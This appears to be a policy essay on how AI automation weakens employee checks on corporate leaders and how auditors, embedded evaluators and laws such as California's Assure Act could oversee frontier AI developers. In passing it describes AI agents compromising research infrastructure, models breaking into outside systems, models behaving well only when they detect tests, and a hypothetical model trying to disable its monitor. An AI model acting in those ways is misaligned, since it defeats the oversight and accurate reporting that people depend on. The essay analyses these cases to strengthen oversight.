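*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that automation could remove an old check on people in power. Even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. A leader with AI systems that did the same work and always obeyed would need the cooperation of far fewer people. The paper is about seizures of state power, and it names the leaders of frontier AI projects among the people most likely to attempt one.

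They have in mind systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development. Corporate deception requires much less skill. WorldCom's managers needed someone to post large round sums to the wrong account and someone to alter a revenue report for the auditor. Current AI agents could do either task.

A scheme may be more likely to stay hidden if it needs fewer employees. Suppose, for illustration, that it needs 40, and each has a 5% chance of exposing it, whatever the others do. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.95 to the 40th power, or about 13%. If the scheme needs only five employees, the chance is about 77%.

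Real employees are a weaker check than this suggests. They follow one another's example, and they may owe their jobs to the leader they would have to expose. Volkswagen's scheme lasted about nine years although engineers and managers in several departments knew of it. When some WorldCom accountants refused to record false entries, others recorded them. Automating employees' work would therefore remove a check that often fails, but the loss would still be serious, because employees exposed more of the large alleged frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied than auditors did.

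A thousand copies of one AI model are also a weaker check on a leader than a thousand employees. The copies have had the same training and tend to respond alike, so if one accepts an instruction, the rest probably will too. In the example above, if one model did all the work and had a 5% chance of refusing, the scheme would go ahead 95% of the time. A leader could also try different wordings in private until one worked, or divide the job into parts that each looked harmless. An accountant who refuses an improper request can later testify about it, whereas an AI system's refusal leaves a log entry that the leader may be able to delete.

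Automation could weaken a leader in one respect. OpenAI's employees helped bring Sam Altman back in 2023 by threatening to leave, and a chief executive with few employees could not count on that support. A board might find such a chief executive easier to replace, as long as it could cut off his access to the company's AI systems.

### Fuller records, and who keeps them

AI agents can leave a much better record of their work than people do. A company can store every instruction an agent receives, every file it opens and every change it makes, with the time and the name of whoever gave the order. Prosecutors had to reconstruct Volkswagen's emissions cheating from emails and testimony after employees had deleted documents. If an AI agent had written the cheating software, a complete log could have shown them who asked for it and when.

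The log is useful only if leaders cannot alter it or decide who reads it. AI developers now keep their own logs. The best recent example of an outsider seeing a developer's internal evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the work and reviewed performance data, staffing data and employee surveys. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems.

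Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster, which is a believable reason. METR had seen the evidence, which is much better than never receiving it, and had negotiated the right to tell readers when redactions affected its findings. But readers cannot check METR's reasoning, and METR could not be sure it had seen everything relevant.

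METR's team also interviewed about 15 employees. An assessor at a largely automated company might have to ask the same questions of AI systems that the company has trained and instructed. Those answers would be about as reliable as the screenshots Wirecard gave its auditor, unless the assessor could check them against something else.

Anthropic plans to go further by embedding evaluators from several outside organisations and giving them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The evaluators are supposed to verify safety practices and report incidents. This would make it harder to withhold records from outsiders, but the arrangement is voluntary, so Anthropic could presumably end it if it went badly.

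AI agents, like leaders, might tamper with logs. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. OpenAI did not report that the agents had altered any logs, but a developer should store records of its agents' work where the agents cannot access them.

Somebody also has to read the records. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Anthropic has also described a possible future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. The people at such a company could not read all of the logs, so they would use AI to search them. An outside body would need its own search system, because leaders who control the search can make sure it finds nothing.

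### Systems that refuse illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey human laws. Such an agent would refuse to forge a bank letter for a finance director, just as an honest clerk would. A companion article about government, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), argues that before officials give agents any power, they should verify that the agents obey the law, even when instructed to break it.

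The proposal treats an AI agent as able to have legal duties without having the rights of a legal person. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) points, as a parallel, to a category in Spanish law for entities that lack legal personality.

Refusal could work quite well at an ordinary company. If Enron had rented its AI agents from an outside supplier, Andrew Fastow could not have retrained them to ignore the law. He could have looked for a more compliant supplier, but that would have taken time and perhaps aroused suspicion. But an AI developer's executives control the training of the system that is supposed to refuse them. Developers already have versions of their models without safety restrictions, which they use for research and testing. An executive who wanted help with a deception could use one of those, or have staff train another. The proposal is therefore weakest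 at the companies that build the systems, unless an outsider can verify which version of a model is doing the company's work and what instructions it has.

An agent also has to recognise that an order is illegal. This is easy if the order is to forge a letter. It is harder if the order is to record network costs as assets, as WorldCom did, and the agent sees only one entry and a plausible explanation from the chief financial officer. A misleading name can also hide what a piece of software does, as when Volkswagen's function for detecting emissions tests was called an "acoustic condition". An agent would be useless if it refused every order it could not fully understand, but easy to fool if it believed every explanation.

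Some harmful concealment is also legal, or arguably so. Boeing said no rule required it to give the FAA the documents about the test pilot's slow reaction. An AI system that did no more than obey the law might also have withheld them.

Finally, a model might behave lawfully only when it detects that it is being tested. A developer could then honestly report that its agents refused every illegal order in its trials, yet be wrong about how they behave at work.

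### Systems that report wrongdoing

An agent that refuses an illegal order leaves the leader free to try something else. Developers could also build agents that alert a director or a regulator, which would restore some of the role employees have played as witnesses. Elizabeth Holmes threatened to sue former employees, but leaders could not threaten such an agent with a lawsuit or dismissal. They could still switch off its reporting, just as they could train it not to refuse.

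Mistakes are a bigger problem when AI agents report crimes than when they refuse tasks. A mistaken refusal wastes a little of someone's time, but a false report may damage an innocent person's reputation or send trade secrets to outsiders. If a company had 30,000 agents that each did ten tasks a day and made one false report in every 10,000 tasks, it would produce 30 false reports a day, or about 11,000 a year. A regulator would soon stop reading them.

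An agent may also lack the context to tell whether what it sees is real. The Anthropic models that broke into outside systems in 2026 had discounted evidence that those systems were real. A model could make the opposite mistake and report a crime invented to test it. Outsiders could exploit this by planting false evidence.

Both employees and AI systems can make false accusations. But an investigator can ask an employee how they know, and the risk the employee takes by reporting is some evidence that they are sincere. An AI system risks nothing, so an investigator would have to judge its report on the documents alone. A sensible compromise is to have the AI system send its concern, with the relevant records, to a person outside the managers' control, who checks it before anyone makes an accusation. This brings back a human witness, though that person knows less than the employee who used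 to do the work.

### What an outside body could take over

The people who remain inside these companies can still get the public's attention. Huamani reports that a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the technology set off much of the debate about slowing it down. Lawmakers could extend legal protection to everyone still working at a developer, which matters more as each insider becomes easier to identify. They could also require people to approve certain steps, such as the release of a model, but the person approving may lack important information. Boeing's chief engineer approved the more powerful version of MCAS and later said he had not known that it relied on one sensor.

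An outside body, such as a regulator or an auditor with the right powers, could replace employees in some of their roles better than in others:

| What employees have done | Could an outside body do it? |
|---|---|
| Kept evidence that leaders wanted to destroy | Yes, if it receives its own copy of the records as agents create them |
| Noticed something odd in the course of their work | Partly, if it can search the records with its own tools |
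| Refused to carry out an order | Only where the company needs its approval, as Volkswagen needed a certificate |
| Told investigators where to look | Rarely, because it knows much less about the business |
| Testified about what leaders said and intended | Only where leaders put their orders in writing |

Keeping evidence is the easiest of these tasks to hand to an outside body, which might do it better than employees. WorldCom's internal auditors had to copy the data themselves, but an outside body could receive a copy automatically.

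Employees can tell investigators where to look, and that is much harder to replace. In 2013, the inspectors who visited Theranos did not know about the room with the Edisons, the company's own blood-testing devices. An outside body with millions of pages of agents' logs could also not know where to look, and a leader who expected it to read them would give the agents innocent reasons for each task. Two executives could also agree on the real reason in a conversation that no system records.

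## Designs for checking an AI developer that may be trying to deceive

Most outside assessors of AI developers still have to trust what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues worked out how much more access, time and money an auditor would need to rely less on that trust. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) range from a few weeks of testing one model to continuous inspection of the whole company.

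### The four assurance levels

| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What it can detect | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The model's answers, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Most of what the company says |
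| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's workings; samples of test logs; interviews across departments | Sloppiness; selective reporting of good results | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, decision or employee, including internal messages about safety | Most concealment and corner-cutting | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
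| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including selective disclosure | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat |

The researchers call their cost estimates very uncertain.

AAL-1 and AAL-2 are not built to catch deliberate deception. An AAL-1 auditor largely takes the company's written statements at face value, including those about how it trained the model. An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model being examined is the one customers use. This could expose a careless company, but the auditor still assumes that nobody is lying. Financial auditors cannot assume that, because their standards require procedures aimed at managers who override controls. Even so, EY approved Wirecard's accounts for about ten years.

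At AAL-3, auditors would look for concealment and follow major decisions as the company made them. Someone other than the developer would have to pay them. Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical outsider would still not rely on such an audit when the stakes were very high. For AAL-4 they borrowed ideas from arms control verification. Several independently chosen teams would examine the company without relying on one another's tools or sources, so a lie that fooled one team would not necessarily fool the others.

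In January 2026 the researchers judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. For now they recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, but a company that followed this advice could still deceive its auditor.

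Later pilots have gone deeper than most earlier assessments. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic looks somewhat like AAL-2, though it examined the pace of research rather than safety practices. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Goodfire (an interpretability company) and Apollo Research (which tests whether models deceive their developers). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that OpenAI was giving them less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September. AAL-3 would require giving an assessor the authority to examine anything it likes, and none of these pilots does that.

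### A failed test that leaders want to hide

Suppose a developer tests whether a new model will try to switch off the software that monitors it. The model tries in 30 of 100 trials, and the company's own limit is five. The chief executive has promised investors a release next month. He tells an AI agent to relabel the result as a configuration error and make the test easier until the model misbehaves only twice. The board and the auditor receive the second result.

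An AAL-1 auditor would see the good result and a signed statement that the company had disclosed everything relevant. The auditor's own tests might provoke the same behaviour, unless the model recognised them as tests. If the tests did not provoke it, the auditor would truthfully report that it had found no problem.

An AAL-2 auditor could read samples of the test logs. If it picked 40 of 400 recorded runs at random, it would have a 10% chance of picking the failed one. That chance would fall to zero if the chief executive had deleted the run, or if the auditor chose from a list he had prepared without it. Repeating the company's test would not help, because the auditor would repeat the easy version. Interviews might have helped if an engineer had run the first test, but an AI agent ran it. Even if the auditor found the failed run, it would see the run labelled as a configuration error and,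 if it assumed good faith, would have little reason to doubt the label.

At AAL-3, the auditor would have continuous access to the logs, so it could see the first result about as soon as the chief executive did. He would then have to explain why he had changed the test. To hide the failure, he would have to tamper with the monitoring beforehand, which is much harder than relabelling a result after seeing it. At AAL-4, tamper-evident records should reveal that tampering. Auditors at the top two levels would also track computing power, because leaders could otherwise run tests on unrecorded machines.

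A chief executive who expected a bad result could choose not to run the test. Even an auditor with full access to the logs would then find no record of a failure. Boeing, for example, never reassessed what would happen if the more powerful version of MCAS failed, so it had no alarming results to hide from the FAA. An auditor can deal with this only by running the test itself or applying a standard that requires the test. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and criteria for success, partly because a company can satisfy a narrow audit while leaving serious risks unexamined.

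### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Most proposals forbid paying an auditor according to its findings. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), adds that developers should not own or govern their assessors or do other significant business with them. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed it, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026). These conditions would still let a developer choose its assessor and decide whether to invite it back. For that reason, Brundage and colleagues consider the ban on results-based payment insufficient, and they wanted progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026.

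The Gujarat experiment supports a more thorough change, in which developers pay into a common fund and somebody else assigns the auditors. But Gujarat's auditors all took much the same measurements, whereas one AI audit may need a specialist in biological weapons and another a specialist in computer security, so random assignment could send the wrong expert. A public body could instead choose the auditor from a list of qualified firms. The developer could object to a conflict of interest but not pick the replacement.

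Keeping auditors from depending on one client would also be hard. Financial regulators often start to worry when a single client supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. There are so few frontier developers that an AI auditor could easily exceed those levels. An auditor that earned all its fees from six developers in equal shares would receive about 17% from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could take on clients outside frontier AI.

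The industry might still influence assessors even if developers did not pay them directly. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the Forum's twelve member organisations have close ties to AI companies through their donors and staff. The head of one member, for example, used to advise OpenAI on policy. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) also finds gaps in the Forum's independence standard. The standard's employment check does not cover pending job offers, for instance, and donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

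Having once worked at a developer is weak evidence of bias, and without former employees there might be too few people able to do the work. An open job offer is more worrying, because the assessor could gain personally from a favourable report. A rule could ban such offers during an audit and for a year or two afterwards. The objection about donors is harder to answer, because replacing developers' fees with philanthropy might not make assessors independent. A compulsory levy, like the one that funds the PCAOB, would avoid both sources of money.

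### Evidence that managers do not handle

An auditor can also seek evidence from sources that a company's managers do not control, as EY eventually did by pressing Wirecard's supposed banks for an answer. An auditor of an AI developer could test a model through an ordinary customer account, ask the victims of a break-in for their records, or receive agents' logs directly.

Assessors also need some privacy from the developer. Brundage and colleagues propose secure environments where the company cannot watch or influence the tests, and a ban on training models on an assessor's questions. The assessor could plant marker data among the questions, which would help to show whether a model had been trained on them. The non-profit OpenMined has tried software for this kind of protected testing with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial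 use.

This approach is seriously limited because, although a bank knows whether it holds an account, there may be no outsider who knows that a developer's internal test failed. An auditor needs the company's own records for that kind of evidence. Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should draw adverse conclusions if the company refuses access without a good reason. KPMG had a similar problem at Wirecard and reported that it could not verify the revenue. An AI auditor would need permission to publish such a statement, because a private complaint to the chief executive would achieve very little.

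Unannounced inspections worked well at Theranos in 2015, after former employees had told the inspectors where to look. They might work less well at an AI developer, where somebody could delete a file while the inspectors were still at reception. Surprise visits would be more useful for interviewing staff before managers could prepare them, or for checking which model was running. Surprise tests of the model would also have to resemble ordinary use, because the model would have a good chance of recognising a test that looked like all the earlier ones.

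### Assessors on site and California's Assure Act

For years, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks come from how a company uses a model internally and whether its monitoring covers every copy. Apollo would benefit from this argument because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the incident supports the argument.

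Embedded evaluators would work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that these evaluators work continuously, publish a detailed report at least every quarter and have a clear way to raise urgent concerns. They would start by examining how the company monitors its own AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models behave as intended. In the hidden test case, an evaluator who was there every day would have had a much better chance of hearing about the first result than one who visited for three weeks.

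California may make this compulsory through AB 1, the Assure Act, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026. According to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development would have to host evaluators assigned by the state. Developers would also have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, and report serious incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were in imminent danger.

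Unlike Illinois's audit law and the White House accord, the bill would take the choice of evaluator away from the developer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, strongly endorses the bill and reports that several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, speaking for themselves, have welcomed it. Lawmakers have only just received the bill and may still change it.

People who spend years inside a company can become too close to it. Enron's directors saw an advantage in having Andersen's staff in the building every day, and Boeing's authorised representatives found it hard to report faults against their employer's interests. Bak-Coleman notes that the idea of embedded evaluators draws on the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Those inspectors work for the regulator, but the evaluators that developers have invited so far work for private organisations that need the developer's consent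 to stay. Rotating evaluators regularly would also help, though each new one would need time to learn how the company works.

Embedding evaluators could also give false reassurance. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that it may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. A developer could still advertise their presence, much as Wirecard cited EY's approval. Even an accurate finding that a company's public model is safe can mislead if the company uses a riskier version internally or changes the public model a week later. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change.

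### Internal auditors and the auditors' auditor

A developer's internal auditors can notice what outside assessors miss, because they know how the company really works. Cynthia Cooper's team at WorldCom found the false entries because it could search the ledger and take its findings to the directors. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a unit that could read every test record without asking permission. In the hypothetical case, it could compare the number of tests run with the number reported to the board and ask about the missing one.

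Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit too dependent on the company to provide credible assurance on its own. They are right, since a chief executive might cut the unit's budget or replace its head. To prevent this, the board could control the unit's budget and its head's pay, and the head could have a right to meet the outside auditor without managers present. But the directors would still have to act on any warnings they received. Enron's directors had ample warning about Fastow's partnerships and approved them anyway.

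Outside auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB. Its standards would need government approval, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Investors put more trust in company accounts when the PCAOB began inspecting audit firms, which suggests that a similar body might make AI audits more credible. But its inspectors would need a detailed standard for frontier AI, and none has been agreed. Without one, they could check whether an auditor had followed its own procedures but not whether the auditor should have approved the model.

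California has taken a first step with its register of AI auditors, which must open by 2029. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected to a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still being developed. Companies could have to pay for several slightly different audits, but states that waited for an international standard might have no independent audits for years. A state could limit the duplication by accepting audits from elsewhere that were at least as strict as its own.

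### Public testing and the power to stop a release

Public bodies can test models themselves, as Britain's AI Security Institute does and the European Commission now has the power to. They don't depend on fees from developers, and they may know about threats they cannot share with a private auditor. California's regulator could reject Volkswagen's explanations because it had tested the updated cars itself.

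An AI regulator that could withhold approval, as California did from Volkswagen's new diesels, could block a model's release until the developer explained a suspicious result, without having to prove fraud. Stalling would then cost the developer money. But the FAA had the same power over the 737 MAX and approved it, because its staff did not understand MCAS, the plane's flight-control software. Approval before release would also come too late if the danger arose while the company was using the model internally.

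California's state government favours stronger powers. A state report recommends independent testing at every stage of development and authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The Assure Act would let the state's Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders to contain a serious incident or make a developer disclose information about one.

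Governments could misuse these powers. An official might delay a model to punish a company that had criticised the government, or to favour a competitor. An official might also use an inspection to obtain customers' private conversations. A regulator can also do harm without a corrupt motive, as when BaFin filed a criminal complaint against two journalists who were investigating a real fraud.

Lawmakers could require any order to stop a release to include written reasons, expire soon and be open to quick appeal in court. They could also let one body inspect a company and another decide whether to shut a model down. These safeguards would slow the government slightly in a real emergency, but the delay seems acceptable because an order could take effect at once and a court could review it within days.

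### Cost, secrets and scarce expertise

Auditors' fees are the smallest burden that audits would place on the largest developers. Even several million dollars a year is much less than the $25 million that Enron paid Andersen for auditing in 2000. These developers may worry more about delays to their releases and the time their best engineers would spend answering questions. The fees would matter more to a small company. If a developer spent $100 million a year on research, a $5 million audit would add 5% to that.

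Leaks could do far more harm. An auditor with deep access might see a model's weights, which a thief could copy and run without the developer's safeguards. At least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues. An auditor who works for several developers might also accidentally pass one company's methods to another.

In mergers, a separate "clean team" reads a rival's confidential papers and stays out of decisions that could exploit them. AI auditors could work the same way, on the developer's premises and equipment. GovAI argues that embedded assessments allow stronger security controls, presumably because sensitive material can stay inside the company. But a developer can use security as an excuse to withhold an embarrassing document. An independent arbitrator with access to the document could quickly decide whether the auditor should see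 it.

The shortage of experts may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. A compulsory system would need many more than the few hundred people who now assess frontier models full-time. Johnson notes that general-purpose technology is difficult to audit. A car has to meet a defined emissions limit, but a general-purpose model has countless uses, and an auditor can test only some. If lawmakers required AAL-3 audits of every frontier developer now, too few people would be qualified to do them, and companies might hire inexperienced auditors who approved almost anything. It makes more sense to start with the few most advanced developers and train people on those audits.

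### The case for self-policing

Companies can act before lawmakers agree on anything. OpenAI signed up its four assessors about two months after Altman's promise, though no law required it to. Developers also know their own models best. *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer and colleagues, describes a dilemma for policymakers, who may lock in ineffective rules if they act too early but leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait. A law could, for example, require a test that models soon learned to recognise, and companies would have to keep running it long after it stopped being useful.

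Punishment may also make companies less open. Much of what the public knows about the break-ins of 2026 comes from developers' voluntary reports. If each report had led to a large fine, some companies might have investigated less thoroughly or described the incidents more vaguely. This is a good reason to treat a promptly reported accident more leniently than a hidden one.

These arguments are much stronger for an honest company that makes mistakes than for one whose leaders want to deceive. In the hypothetical case, the chief executive would be policing himself. Bauer-Kahan's office draws the opposite lesson from the voluntary reports. It says the public had to rely on the companies' willingness to share information, because it is unclear whether any of the incidents, including the one at Hugging Face, met California's current threshold for mandatory reporting.

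Voluntary promises are also easy to weaken. When OpenAI announced its assessors, it presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, and Mowshowitz noticed that it did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. Mowshowitz hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access. To keep some of the flexibility of self-policing, lawmakers could let each developer write its own safety plan, as California does now, but have the state choose who checks it.
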